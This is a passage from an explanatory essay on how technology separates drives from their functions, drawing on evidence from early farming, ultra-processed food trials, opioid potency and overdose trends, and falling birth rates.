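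The models also cover only one drive at a time. A person who wants good food may also want to save money, stay healthy and get home for dinner, and any of these wishes can rule out the tastiest option. The models describe how the most extreme available option shifts as options multiply, for a single unopposed drive. How closely an average person's behavior follows that shift depends on how sated they are and what else they want.

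## How far have farming and food processing separated taste from nutrition?

Food offers the longest record of people changing what satisfies a drive. They went from wild foods to grain, then learned to refine sugar, and in the past century moved much of their cooking into factories. Researchers have run controlled experiments on how people eat factory-made food, but for the first farmers they have only skeletons, which are hard to interpret.

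### From wild foods to grain

Foragers got sweetness mainly from fruit and honey, and much of their other food was tough. *The Elevated Susceptibility to Diabetes in India* describes robust teeth in India's Mesolithic foragers, a sign of a coarse, high-fiber diet. Farming began to replace foraging there around 8,000 years ago. It gave people more starch, from fewer kinds of plants, in a form they could store and grind. Bread and porridge are softer than wild roots but less sweet than ripe fruit, so farming did not obviously offer stronger tastes than foraging had.

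Farming seems to have harmed early farmers' health. In the 1980s, researchers comparing skeletons from many regions found that after the transition to farming, adults generally became shorter and signs of bone disease became more common. According to *Evolution of Lactase Persistence*, later work has largely confirmed this, although in some places height stayed the same or rose for a while. Serious illness or food shortage in childhood can also leave permanent defects in tooth enamel, and in India such defects show interrupted growth over the period when farming emerged.

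*Evolution of Lactase Persistence* gives two main reasons for the decline in height. First, early farmers faced a greater risk of famine and ate a narrower range of nutrients. Second, their permanent settlements exposed them to more infections, which has little to do with taste or even food.

The damage from the shift to farming wasn't permanent either. In *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016) studied 407 adult skeletons from foraging and farming populations in Central and Southeast Europe. They describe impaired growth among early farmers, then gradual recovery over 6,000 years while people went on farming.

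### Reading the skeletons

Europe's early farmers may have been shorter partly because they had different ancestors. Researchers can estimate a dead person's genetic height by adding up the small effects of many variants in their DNA. *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* reports that European hunter-gatherers were genetically tall and that genetic height dropped sharply at the transition to farming. It then rose as farmers mixed with hunter-gatherers, and rose further when people with tall ancestry arrived from the steppe. Ancestry could therefore explain part of both the decline and the recovery in height.

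These estimates leave out diet and disease, so they can't show how much of the decline farming caused. A better test would compare each person's actual height with the height their DNA predicts. But actual height is also uncertain, and *Quantitative Human Paleogenetics* notes that estimates from one person's thigh, shin and arm bones can differ substantially.

Some of the decline may also have begun before farming. Mesolithic Europeans still lived by foraging, yet according to *Evolutionary Strategies for Body Size*, Cox and colleagues found that people of the Early Upper Paleolithic were taller than both Mesolithic and Neolithic people.

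Bone disease is also hard to interpret because of what archaeologists call the *osteological paradox*. Suppose the same infection strikes two villages. In the first, 30 weak children die within days, before the illness can mark their bones. In the second, 30 stronger children survive for years with scarred bones. An archaeologist who counts scars will conclude that the second village was less healthy, although its children coped better. *Frailty or resilience?* explains that the problem arises because people differ in frailty and a cemetery contains only those who died.

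Despite the paradox, skeletal marks carry some information about health, though not necessarily what archaeologists have assumed. Archaeologists often take small pores in the skull as a sign of poor health, but doctors rarely record them in living patients. *Childhood skeletal lesions common in prehistory are present in living forager-farmers* reports that these lesions also occur in living people and predict markers of immune function in adulthood. The debate continues, most recently in a review by McFadden, Anderson and colleagues (2026), *From Optimism to Opportunity*. The case that early farming harmed health is reasonably strong, because evidence from height, teeth and bones agrees in many places, but the size of the harm is uncertain.

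### Taste or scarcity?

Even if farming did great harm, that would support the argument about proxies only if people took up farming to satisfy a drive. Archaeologists disagree about why they did. Some have proposed that people first grew grain to brew beer, which would fit the argument well. Others think that growing populations or a changing climate made wild food scarce. In that case, early farmers ate a poor diet because it was the best they could get, rather than because they preferred its taste.

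The skeletal evidence fits scarcity somewhat better, since a family that lived on a few crops and sometimes starved was hardly choosing the tastiest of many foods. But this evidence comes from farmers who already depended on their fields. By then there may have been too many of them to go back to foraging, because settled life shortened the time between births. The evidence is less useful for explaining why people first planted seeds. Farming is therefore weak evidence that technology separates taste from nutrition, even though it was the largest change in diet before modern times.

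### Refined sugar

Refined sugar fits the argument better because it concentrates a taste that people already sought. A 180-gram apple contains roughly 19 grams of sugar, or nearly five teaspoons, along with water, fiber and some vitamins, and takes several minutes to eat. Refining cane or beet removes nearly everything except the sugar, and a drink can deliver that much sugar in a few swallows.

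Sugar still supplies energy, so the gap between taste and nutrition is narrower for sugar than for sucralose. But sugar can do harm that sucralose doesn't. Bacteria in the mouth turn it into acid that rots teeth, and its calories add to those from the rest of a person's diet.

Sugar's effects on a modern population are difficult to isolate. According to *Advances in Nutrition Science and Integrative Physiology*, about 90 percent of the added sugar Americans consume comes in ultra-processed food, which differs from home cooking in many other ways.

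### Twenty people in a hospital ward

The term *ultra-processed* comes from NOVA, a system that sorts foods into four groups by how much industry has processed them. Ultra-processed foods, the fourth group, are industrial formulations made with little whole food and often with additives. They include soft drinks, most packaged snacks and many ready meals, and they now supply more than half of the calories Americans eat.

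*Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain* (Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues, 2019) reports the first randomized trial of how ultra-processed diets affect the amount people eat. Ten men and ten women lived in a ward at the US National Institutes of Health for 28 days, spending two weeks on an ultra-processed diet and two on an unprocessed one, in random order. The researchers offered them about twice the energy they needed and told them to eat as much or as little as they liked. The meals offered on the two diets contained similar amounts of energy, sugar, fat, fiber and salt.

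People ate 508 more kilocalories a day on the ultra-processed diet than on the unprocessed one. They gained 0.9 kilograms in two weeks on the ultra-processed diet and lost the same amount on the unprocessed diet. All of the extra energy came from carbohydrate and fat, while protein intake hardly changed. Total sugar doesn't explain the difference, because people ate about 93 grams a day on the ultra-processed diet and 97 on the unprocessed diet. However, about half of the sugar in the ultra-processed meals was added, compared with almost none in the unprocessed meals.

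The participants also rated the two diets as about equally pleasant. This counts against the simplest version of the argument, that people overeat modern food because it tastes better, since the participants ate more of it without liking it more. They ate it faster, and Hall and colleagues suggest that people may swallow soft food before their bodies signal fullness.

Fullness is itself a proxy, since people eat until they feel full, and by then they have usually eaten enough. Filling up on wild foods took a lot of chewing and supplied a moderate amount of energy. If a food has more energy in each mouthful, people take in more energy before they feel equally full. On this account, technology has weakened the signal to stop eating as well as making food more attractive.

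The trial's meals were free and people couldn't choose the menu, so the result doesn't show how price or convenience affects what people buy. Participants also spent one day a week in a sealed chamber, eating a separate fixed menu. They ate almost the same amount on both diets on those days, so the effect may depend on the particular meals.

Each diet was also tested for only two weeks. Daily intake fell by about 25 kilocalories with each passing day on the ultra-processed diet, against 8 on the unprocessed diet. If both trends had continued in a straight line, the difference would have vanished after about five weeks. There is no reason to expect a straight line, and the difference was still 459 kilocalories a day in the second week. But multiplying the average daily difference of 508 kilocalories by 365 would not be a sound way to predict a year's weight gain.

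### Processing, energy density or texture?

Hall and colleagues did not set out to identify the cause, and their two diets differed in ways other than processing. The diets matched in energy density (kilocalories per gram) only when drinks, which contained added fiber, were counted. Without drinks, the ultra-processed meals had 1.96 kilocalories per gram and the unprocessed meals had 1.06. The ultra-processed diet also had slightly less protein. If people eat until they have had enough protein, this difference could explain at most about half of the effect.

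Ciarán Forde, a food scientist at Wageningen University in the Netherlands, thinks energy density and eating speed mostly explain why people eat more calories on ultra-processed diets. *Energy Density and Eating Rate Moderate Energy Intake from UPF's* (Forde, 2025) describes a 1998 trial by Stubbs and colleagues in which six lean men ate food whose energy density the researchers had secretly altered. The men ate about 2,420 kilocalories a day at the lowest density and 3,860 at the highest. Forde argues that making the minimally processed diet the denser one could reverse the results of the ultra-processed food trials.

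His own group tested texture in *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets* (Forde, Heuven and colleagues, 2025). They gave 41 adults two equally energy-dense diets, each about 95 percent ultra-processed, one made up of foods that people eat slowly and the other of foods they eat quickly. Over two weeks, people ate 369 fewer kilocalories a day on the slow diet, although they liked both about equally. Body weight didn't differ between the diets, but participants lost 0.43 kilograms of fat on the slow one. Both diets were ultra-processed, so processing itself can't be the whole explanation for how much people ate.

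Forde declares many travel costs and speaker fees, including some from PepsiCo and Mondelez, and food companies have an interest in the conclusion that they can fix their products by changing the texture. But preliminary results from Hall, then a US government scientist, are consistent with Forde's claim about density. *Unraveling the Mechanisms of Ultra-processed Foods* (Hall, 2024) presented an interim analysis of 18 people who each ate four diets for a week each. One diet was minimally processed. The other three were ultra-processed but differed in energy density and in their share of "hyper-palatable" foods, whose mix of fat, sugar, starch and salt makes them especially tempting.

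People ate about 1,000 kilocalories a day more on the ultra-processed diet that was high in both hyper-palatable foods and energy density than on the minimally processed one. Hall also gives differences of about 200, 630 and 170 kilocalories, which add up to 1,000 and appear to be the steps between the diets. If so, removing hyper-palatable foods cut intake by 200 kilocalories and lowering energy density cut it by a further 630, which would leave only 170 for everything else about processing. The 200 and 170 kilocalorie differences could be due to chance. As in 2019, people found the diets about equally pleasant, but this time they also ate them at similar speeds, so fast eating isn't necessary for the effect.

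A smaller Japanese trial found almost as large a difference. Nine men with obesity ate 814 kilocalories a day more on an ultra-processed diet, which the researchers attributed to less chewing, according to the nutritionist Nestle (2024). But the ultra-processed diet was also nearly twice as energy-dense, so the trial can't separate the effect of chewing from that of energy density.

*The sustained effect of texture-based eating rate on food intake* (2026) reports that people compensate poorly when researchers covertly change the energy density of their food. *Time to revisit the passive overconsumption hypothesis?* uses data from Hall's 2019 trial to argue that people show some sensitivity to calories in energy-rich meals. Both claims can be true if people adjust how much they eat, but not by enough to offset the difference in calories.

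A reanalysis of the same 2019 data by Jeffrey Brunstrom and colleagues suggests that people also seek out vitamins and minerals. Participants on the unprocessed diet chose a lot of fruit and vegetables. Their meals were 57 percent heavier than those on the ultra-processed diet but contained less energy, according to HealthDay's *People on Unprocessed Diet Eat More Food But Fewer Calories* (2026). The reanalysis, *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake*, reports that they also got 36 percent more micronutrients. Foods with less than one kilocalorie per gram supplied 42 percent of those micronutrients on the unprocessed diet but only 5 percent on the ultra-processed one, where vitamins came mostly from foods with more energy per gram.

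If Brunstrom is right, people have a kind of "nutritional intelligence", and fortified snacks exploit it by combining vitamins with calories. This proxy gap would be subtler than an excess of sweetness. But the researchers developed the explanation after seeing the data, and the participants may simply have enjoyed fruit. The explanation is also hard to reconcile with Ramirez's point that animals lack specific tastes for many nutrients they need.

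The longest of the recent trials found a milder effect. *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines* (2025) reports on 55 adults in England who were overweight or had obesity and normally got at least half of their energy from ultra-processed food. Each was to spend eight weeks on an ultra-processed diet and eight on a minimally processed one, both in line with official dietary advice. They lost weight even on the ultra-processed diet, about 1 percent, compared with about 2 percent on the minimally processed one. Processing made a difference, perhaps because the ultra-processed diet was again more energy-dense.

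When researchers match diets more closely, the effect on appetite becomes harder to find. A team at Virginia Tech matched an ultra-processed diet to an unprocessed one on 22 characteristics, including energy density, and offered 27 people aged 18 to 25 a buffet after two weeks on each. SciTechDaily's *Ultra-Processed Foods May Be Rewiring Young Americans To Overeat* reports that the group as a whole ate no more after the ultra-processed diet, but those aged 18 to 21 did. With so few participants, the difference in one age group may be chance. The team also fixed how much people ate during each diet, so the study measured only what they chose to eat afterwards.

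Processing could still affect the body in other ways. SciTechDaily's *Same Calories, Same Nutrients* describes another Virginia Tech experiment, in which healthy adults released more insulin after an ultra-processed meal than after a minimally processed one with the same energy, fat, carbohydrate and protein. However, the meals had different protein sources, and the experiment doesn't show that the extra insulin harmed anyone.

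As of 2026, the trials remain small and short. *Ultra-processed foods and cardiometabolic risk* reports that each had about 10 to 55 participants and that no diet lasted more than eight weeks. The trials support the claim that common modern foods can make people eat more than they need. They give much less support to the idea that processing itself is harmful. According to epocrates, the nutrition researcher Xiaowen Wang warns that avoiding all ultra-processed food can make a diet worse, because some of it is healthy.

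### Heavier people and fewer famines

Obesity has risen in most of the world during the decades in which industrial food spread. WHO's *Obesity and overweight* (2025) defines obesity as a body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in meters) of at least 30. About 890 million adults met that definition in 2022. According to WHO's *Obesity*, the share of adults with obesity rose from 7 percent in 1990 to 16 percent in 2022, and the share among those aged 5 to 19 rose from 2 to 8 percent. In the United States, the National Center for Health Statistics found obesity in about 40 percent of adults in 2021–2023, up from about 30 percent in 1999–2000.

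These figures cover whole populations, so they are better evidence about ordinary behavior than any extreme product. They don't isolate taste as the cause. WHO also blames less physical activity for the rise in obesity, and links it to greater food security, which most people would welcome. A population that can't afford to overeat will have little obesity, however tempting its food is. Still, plentiful food does some serious harm, as WHO attributes 3.7 million deaths in 2021 to excess weight.

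Food technology has also kept people alive. Famines kill a much smaller share of humanity than they did a century ago. Higher yields, canning, refrigeration and faster transport all contributed, as did peace and competent government. Modern famines mostly follow wars. Hall and colleagues acknowledge that ultra-processed foods are cheap, keep well and rarely carry dangerous microbes. In their trial, the ingredients for a week of ultra-processed meals at 2,000 kilocalories a day cost $106, compared with $151 for unprocessed meals.

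Some food technologies improve nutrition or safety with little or no change in taste. Iodized salt tastes like ordinary salt but prevents goiter, a swelling of the thyroid caused by a lack of iodine. Pasteurization kills dangerous bacteria in milk and leaves most of its flavor. Both narrow the gap between taste and nutrition, because eating the same foods for pleasure is now better for health. Appetite-reducing drugs and sugar taxes are later attempts to limit the harm of overeating.

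Whether a cheap, energy-dense food meets a nutritional need also depends on who eats it. A packet of biscuits may keep a hungry child growing but add to the weight of a parent who already eats enough. WHO reports that undernutrition and obesity often occur in the same country and even in the same household.

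## How far has chemistry separated drug reward from any benefit?

Heroin produces the kind of pleasure and relief that otherwise comes from eating, company or the end of pain. It does this by acting directly on the brain, without any of those events, and it supplies nothing the body needs, whereas even the unhealthiest snack supplies energy. Drugs are therefore the clearest case of a wide proxy gap, although some of the same molecules are very useful in medicine.

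*Revealing the paradox of drug reward in human evolution* (Sullivan, Hagen and Hammerstein, 2008) describes how drugs act on the brain's reward system. Cells in the midbrain release dopamine, a chemical messenger, into the nucleus accumbens, a region of the forebrain. Cocaine and amphetamine raise dopamine there directly, while opiates such as morphine suppress cells that normally inhibit the dopamine cells.

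Researchers, who at first equated dopamine with pleasure, later found that dopamine cells respond to a reward only when it is unexpected, and that their activity dips when an expected reward fails to arrive. If dopamine marks how far a reward exceeds the prediction, an animal that has learned to expect its dinner gets little dopamine from it. A drug that raises dopamine chemically could keep registering as better than expected, however often a person had taken it.

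Another theory separates "wanting" from "liking" and ties dopamine only to wanting. If it is right, someone could increasingly want a drug while enjoying it less. A long-term user in this state would get little satisfaction from the drug, let alone any benefit.

### False signals or familiar toxins?

In *Psychoactive drug use in evolutionary perspective*, Nesse and Berridge (1997) trace the danger of drug use to the novelty of pure drugs and direct ways of taking them. A drug that feels good gives "a false signal of a fitness benefit", as though the user had found food or a mate. People may then keep taking it after it stops bringing pleasure.

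Sullivan and Hagen (2002), in *Psychotropic substance-seeking*, disputed that drugs are new, arguing that human ancestors lived with psychoactive plants for millions of years. The 2008 paper adds that it is puzzling for the brain to find nicotine, morphine and cocaine rewarding, because plants evolved these poisons to deter the animals that eat them. Tobacco plants that researchers had altered to make less nicotine lost three times as much leaf to herbivores as ordinary ones. The reward is even more puzzling if human ancestors met these poisons regularly.

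The evidence that human ancestors kept eating plant poisons comes largely from liver enzymes. The cytochrome P450 enzymes carry out a key step in breaking down over 90 percent of the drugs and other foreign chemicals that enter a mammal's body. If our ancestors had stopped eating plant poisons, random mutations would gradually have disabled these enzymes, but that mostly didn't happen. When researchers sequenced 11 of the genes in 93 people of varied ancestry, they found only about a quarter as much variation that alters the enzyme as variation that leaves it unchanged, which suggests that selection had been removing harmful changes.

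This is good evidence that people ate poisonous plants but weaker evidence that they took drugs, because the enzymes also deal with toxins in ordinary food. A forager who chewed a bitter leaf also got a much smaller dose than a modern user does. The liver destroys more than half of a swallowed dose of morphine before the drug reaches the rest of the body, but an injected dose reaches the brain without passing through the liver first.

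For modern drugs, the two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Nesse and Berridge's claim is about how pure drugs are and how directly they act on the brain, so a long history of people using leaves and seed pods doesn't contradict it. *Classical and novel psychoactive substances* (2013) combines the two views, accepting that people may once have benefited from eating some toxic plants but arguing that distillation and purification developed faster than humans could evolve defenses.

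The accounts still differ over why people start using drugs. A first cigarette often makes people feel sick, which a false signal of benefit doesn't easily explain. Hagen, Roulette and Sullivan (2013) point out that popular drugs set off nearly all of the body's defenses against toxins, and conclude that toxicity must be part of why people use them. Humans may have evolved to seek small doses of plant poisons because the poisons harmed their parasites more than they harmed humans. If so, tobacco would once have had a function, at doses far below a smoker's. This hypothesis can't explain much about fentanyl use, because no plant makes fentanyl.

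Morphine removes pain but leaves the bodily damage that usually accompanies it. Even so, Nesse notes in *An evolutionary perspective on substance abuse* that people routinely and safely block pain, coughing and anxiety. These defenses do little harm compared with the harm they can prevent, so selection would favor defenses that are triggered too often. After an operation, when surgeons have already dealt with the damage, relieving the pain is usually a benefit. Many people have too little access to this relief. According to the latest annual report of the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), summarized by Anderson (2026) in *Half a Million Dead, One in Twelve Treated*, West and Central Africa had 25 standard daily doses of medical opioids per million people, compared with nearly 18,000 in rich countries.

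### From opium to nitazenes

Opioids include opium, drugs derived from it, and synthetic drugs that act on the same receptors. Over two centuries, chemists have developed far more potent opioids, which produce the same effect at a much smaller dose.

| Drug | Origin | Approximate potency by weight (morphine = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Opium | Dried sap of the opium poppy, in use for thousands of years | 0.1 |
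| Morphine | Friedrich Sertürner isolated it from opium around 1804 | 1 |
| Heroin | Charles Alder Wright made it from morphine in 1874, and Bayer sold it from 1898 | 2 to 3 |
| Fentanyl | Paul Janssen's company made it around 1960 | 100 |
| Nitazenes | Chemists at the Swiss firm Ciba made the first ones in the late 1950s | Varies widely; about 1,000 for etonitazene in animals |

The nitazenes are as old as fentanyl but reached the street later. Laboratories have identified them in 37 countries, but only since 2019. For some 60 years, the strongest opioids that chemists could make were far stronger than anything most users could buy. Chemists knew how to make these drugs, but sellers also had to find them worth selling.

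Sellers keep adding new drugs. CBS News' *Overdose deaths fall for 3rd straight year* (2026) reports that dealers mix cychlorphine, an opioid described as up to 10 times as strong as fentanyl, into other drugs without telling buyers. UNODC (2026) reports that cychlorphine severely slows breathing in mice at lower doses than fentanyl does.

### Potency, speed and price

UNODC puts fentanyl at roughly 50 times the strength of heroin. Like the figures for sweeteners, this number compares equal weights of the two substances and doesn't measure how good they feel.

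Higher potency mainly reduces the margin for error. Suppose a dose of heroin is 10 milligrams and the equivalent dose of fentanyl is 0.2 milligrams. If a dealer accidentally adds an extra milligram of the drug, the heroin dose becomes 10 percent stronger, but the fentanyl dose becomes six times as strong, which could easily kill.

A drug's reward also depends on how fast it reaches the brain. Doctors began injecting morphine in the 1850s, after patients had been swallowing it for decades. Injection made the effect faster and more intense, and people learned to connect taking the drug more closely with the reward.

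Cocaine shows the difference between strength and speed more plainly. Coca leaves, which people in the Andes have chewed for thousands of years, contain less than 1 percent cocaine. Albert Niemann concentrated the drug when he isolated it in pure form around 1860. Crack, which spread through American cities in the 1980s, is a smokable form of cocaine that reaches the brain within seconds. Compared with powder cocaine, its main novelties were speed and the low price of a single dose, although Graham lists it among the concentrated forms of less addictive drugs.

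How people take a drug can also do more harm than its potency. Of the 492,000 deaths that UNODC attributed to illicit drugs in 2023, about 172,500 were direct deaths such as poisonings. Liver disease from hepatitis C accounted for 46 percent of the total and HIV for another 15 percent. Both viruses spread through shared needles, so clean needles would prevent many of these deaths without making any drug weaker.

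A cheap drug can spread even if nobody prefers it. According to UNODC, fentanyl costs both producers and consumers much less than heroin, and at first, people who bought heroin didn't know it contained fentanyl. Sellers chose the stronger drug for them. This counts against the simplest form of the proxy argument, in which people move to whatever satisfies a drive most strongly. It fits better with the part of the argument about competition among sellers, though here they competed on cost rather than temptation.

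### Does prohibition favor stronger drugs?

Richard Cowan, who campaigned to legalize marijuana, proposed an "iron law of prohibition" in 1986, which holds that stricter enforcement leads to harder drugs. Stronger drugs cost less to smuggle per dose. At the doses above, a gram of heroin contains 100 doses and a gram of fentanyl contains 5,000. If smuggling a gram of either costs $50, smuggling adds 50 cents to a dose of heroin and 1 cent to a dose of fentanyl. If tougher policing doubles that cost, a dose of heroin goes up by another 50 cents and a dose of fentanyl by only another cent.

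After the Taliban banned opium, production in Afghanistan fell by 95 percent, from 6,200 tons in 2022 to an estimated 296 tons in 2025, and heroin prices in 12 major markets doubled in two years. Drink and Drugs News' *Global opioid market at a 'turning point', says UNODC* reports UNODC's warning that the move from plant opiates to synthetic drugs could become permanent. IDPC's *Documenting failure, avoiding solutions* (2026), from a network that campaigns against punitive drug policy, argues that illegal markets keep adapting to law enforcement. Bans on named substances also give chemists a reason to invent others. Since 2014 the international system has placed 92 new substances under control, while 118 appeared for the first time in 2024 alone.

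Prohibition gives sellers a reason to concentrate drugs, but it can't be the whole explanation, because they also need the chemicals and the skill. Heroin is illegal almost everywhere, yet more than 99 percent of fentanyl seizures take place in North America, according to UNODC's *List of findings*. UNODC also finds that synthetic drugs are still far from replacing plant-based ones worldwide. Legal companies developed heroin, fentanyl and the nitazenes, so medicine as well as smuggling rewards potency. Recent American experience even suggests that enforcement can weaken a drug, at least for a while, if it makes the ingredients scarce.

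### Rising use, and the American rise and fall in deaths

An estimated 331 million people used an illicit drug in 2024, a record, according to UN News' *Global drug use reaches record high as increasingly potent synthetic drugs spread* (2026). That was 6.2 percent of people aged 15 to 64, up from 5.2 percent a decade earlier. The number of users grew by 34 percent, though Chloé Carpentier, UNODC's chief of research, attributed part of the increase to population growth and better data. Most users take cannabis. About 63 million people have a drug use disorder, and one in 12 of them gets treatment.

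Drug overdoses in the United States killed 1.1 people per 100,000 in 1979 and 32.3 per 100,000 in 2022, according to *Causes of the recent rise & decline in US overdose deaths* (Dasgupta, 2026). A 1999 change in how officials classified deaths accounts for a small part of the increase. Deaths peaked at 112,418 in the 12 months to August 2023, then fell by about 40 percent to an estimated 66,937 in the 12 months to April 2026, which was still almost 18 times the 1979 rate per 100,000 people.

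The United States had 105,007 drug overdose deaths in 2023 and 79,384 in 2024, according to *Trends in Drug Form at Overdose Death Scenes and in Fentanyl Concentrations* (Tanz, Whitley and colleagues, 2026). CDC's *U.S. Overdose Deaths Decrease for Third Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026) gives a provisional total of 69,973 for 2025. Deaths fell 12 percent nationally in the year to March 2026 but rose in 430 counties, according to *U.S. drug overdose deaths falling, CDC estimates, but some areas still struggling* (Jennings, 2026).

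Researchers don't agree on why deaths fell. Naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, became easier to get, and treatment expanded. Some users changed how they take drugs. Fewer people may also be at risk, partly because fewer teenagers start using drugs and so many users have died. The pandemic probably contributed to the earlier rise in deaths, and its end to the fall. Dasgupta cites an estimate that pandemic-related factors caused up to 49 percent of the increase in 2020.

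The explanation most relevant to potency concerns supply. Peter Reuter and colleagues at the University of Maryland argue that China restricted the chemicals traffickers use to make fentanyl, according to The Independent's *US overdose deaths fell through most of 2025, federal data reveals* (2026). The US Drug Enforcement Administration found that fentanyl's purity rose early in the pandemic and fell after 2022, and more American Reddit users reported a fentanyl "drought" in 2023. Little is known about what the Chinese government did, and the article calls the paper a bit speculative. In Dasgupta's data, the death rate peaked before mid-2023 in 45 states, including 25 where it peaked in 2020 or 2021. A Chinese crackdown in 2023 could have sped up the decline in those states but can't have started it. Dasgupta warns against explaining the national turning point by any single outside cause.

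### More people harmed, or more harm to each?

Deaths can rise because more people use a drug or because each user is more likely to die. Worldwide, opioid use has hardly grown as synthetic opioids have spread, though it should have if stronger products drew people in. UNODC's *Global and regional trends in opioid use* shows only slightly more users in 2024 than in 2019. For opiates, which come from the poppy, UNODC's *Global and regional trends in opiate use* shows a small decline, from 0.61 percent of people in 2020 to 0.57 percent in 2024.

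More people started using opioids early in the American epidemic because a moderately strong legal drug became widely available. Purdue Pharma marketed OxyContin aggressively, and doctors prescribed it widely. Its active ingredient, oxycodone, is at most about twice as potent as morphine. More people were therefore at risk when fentanyl made the illegal supply more dangerous.

Comparisons between American regions provide the best evidence that potency raises the harm per user. Fentanyl powder is generally purer and stronger than the counterfeit pills that used to dominate the West. Tanz and colleagues tracked the form of the drug in fentanyl deaths, along with fentanyl levels in the urine of people in addiction treatment. Between early 2023 and late 2025, the share of fentanyl deaths in the West with signs of powder rose by 73.6 percent, while the share with signs of pills fell by 72.4 percent.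 Urine levels there fell by 59.3 percent until the third quarter of 2024, then rose by 268.4 percent over the next two years, ending about 50 percent above where they began. In the other three regions, urine levels fell by 34 to 65 percent. Deaths rose in several western states from late 2024.

The timing fits, but people in treatment aren't typical users, and urine levels also depend on how much and how recently someone took the drug. Brandon Marshall, who studies overdose trends at Brown University, suspects that people in Arizona, Colorado and New Mexico are also combining fentanyl with methamphetamine more often.

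A comparison between countries supports the same conclusion. The United States has about 4 percent of the world's people, yet its 105,007 overdose deaths in 2023 equal about 61 percent of UNODC's worldwide figure for direct drug deaths. South Asia has more opioid users than any other region but hardly any recorded fentanyl. However, the two death counts come from different sources, and American authorities record overdoses far more thoroughly than most. UNODC's comparison of drugs in *Direct drug-related deaths* uses toxicology findings from only 66 countries.

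Cocaine production reached 4,100 tons in 2024, more than four times the level of a decade earlier, and cocaine has become the second most common type of drug involved in direct drug deaths. The available data don't separate the effect of more people using cocaine from that of greater harm to each user. The drug itself is the same as in 1860, so greater supply is a more likely cause of any recent change than chemistry.

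Counts of users are also too unreliable to show small changes. Dawn's *Opioid use more widespread than previously thought* reports that UNODC's estimate of opioid users for 2017 was 56 percent higher than its estimate for 2016, a jump far too large to reflect one year of new users. Nobody counted morphine users before and after the syringe arrived in the 19th century, so no one can say whether injection increased their number, the harm to each, or both. But millions of people in China were smoking opium by 1900, which shows that a drug with a tenth of morphine's potency can spread widely. Tobacco, too, kills about 8 million people a year, roughly 16 times as many as all illicit drugs together.

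## Has technology separated sex and status from having children?

Sex leads to children directly, and status once led to them indirectly, by bringing mates, food and allies. For most of history, people left more children as technology improved. They should have left fewer if technology had steadily separated these two drives from their function. Birth rates fell only in the past two or three centuries, and in most of the world only in the past few decades.

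### More food, more people

Farmers had more children than foragers. The share of young skeletons in cemeteries rises abruptly after farming begins, and a higher birth rate would explain this because a population with more children has more young people among its dead. *When the world's population took off* estimates from this change that farming added about two births per woman. The increase may have been much larger in the Levant, one of the first places where people farmed. Bocquet-Appel compared 200 cemeteries and estimated that women there had 4.5 births before farming and 10 after, according to *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture*.

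Cemeteries don't show how many people were alive, so archaeologists also count radiocarbon dates, assuming that more people leave more remains to date. Downey, Bocaege and colleagues (2014), in *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe*, found that the two methods agree, with both showing faster population growth in Europe after farming arrived.

The growth didn't last. *Demography of the Early Neolithic Population in Central Balkans* describes a two-stage theory. In the first stage, cereals and settled life let women have more children, and populations grew by 1 to 2 percent a year. In the second, infections, shorter breastfeeding and a poorer diet killed more people, especially infants, until deaths matched births. Growth that fast couldn't continue, because even at 1 percent a year, a village of 100 would have had about 2 million people after 1,000 years.

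Farming wasn't the only cause of such population growth. Freeman, Gil and colleagues (2024) report in *A model of long-term population growth* that populations on almost every continent had long periods of nearly exponential growth, separated by declines, whether or not people farmed. In their model, any innovation that lets a region feed more people can start a new round of growth.

Thomas Malthus explained in 1798 why such gains would not make people richer for long. In *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, Ashraf and Galor (2011) put his theory into equations and tested it. In their model, output per worker is y = (AX/L)^α, where A is technology, X is land, L is the number of workers and α lies between 0 and 1. Parents spend a fixed share γ of their income on children, and each surviving child costs ρ, so each adult raises γy/ρ children. The population stops changing when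 each adult raises one child, which happens when income equals ρ/γ. That income doesn't depend on A, so in the long run better technology increases the population in proportion to A but leaves income per worker unchanged.

Suppose α is one half and technology suddenly doubles. Income rises by 41 percent, so the next generation is 41 percent larger. With more people on the same land, income is only 19 percent above its old level, so the following generation is 19 percent larger than the one before it. This continues until the population has doubled and income is back where it started.

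To test the theory, Ashraf and Galor compared countries by how long ago their inhabitants took up farming, since early farmers also tended to be ahead in other technologies. Among 31 countries with income estimates for the year 1500, a 1 percent longer history of farming went with 1.34 percent more people per square kilometer but only 0.16 percent more income, and the income difference could be due to chance. Similarly, 1 percent more productive land went with 0.58 percent higher density and 0.04 percent higher income.

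The result for density is more secure than the result for income. The density result holds in a sample of 147 countries. It also holds when Ashraf and Galor use the number of wild species suitable for domestication to predict when farming began, which helps rule out some other explanations. Historical income estimates are rough and cover few countries. When Ashraf and Galor gave more weight to countries with better income data, the effect on income in the year 1000 rose from 0.07 to 0.12 percent and became weakly significant, but it was still far smaller than the effect on population.

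Before industrialization, people turned better technology into more surviving descendants, so the gap didn't widen when measured by children, although early farmers' health probably suffered. Ashraf and Galor's model assumes that parents do this and doesn't explain why, so the result is compatible both with parents who wanted large families and with parents who wanted only sex.

### Fewer births in richer times

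The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* puts the world's fertility rate at 2.25 births per woman, down from 3.31 in 1990. The *replacement rate*, at which a population without migration stays the same size, is about 2.1, and somewhat higher where many children die. More than two-thirds of humanity live in countries with fertility below that rate, according to Economics Observatory's *How could falling birth rates reshape the global economy*. MUFG's *Startling Math of TFR* (2026) uses UN estimates and shows only Saudi Arabia above 2.1 among the 20 largest economies, at 2.27. India is at 1.93, and the lowest is 0.76.

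World population is still growing because the large generations born when birth rates were higher are now having children. The United Nations expects it to rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then decline slightly by 2100. UN demographers put the chance of a peak this century at 80 percent, up from about 30 percent a decade earlier.

The economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde thinks UN fertility estimates are too high in many countries, according to The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Demographic Winter Is Coming*. In an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), he and Patrick Norrick conclude that humanity is probably already below replacement fertility. They fitted a model to 236 countries and found that the trend the countries share peaked in 1978. Trends specific to each country now drive the decline, and 219 of these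 are downward.

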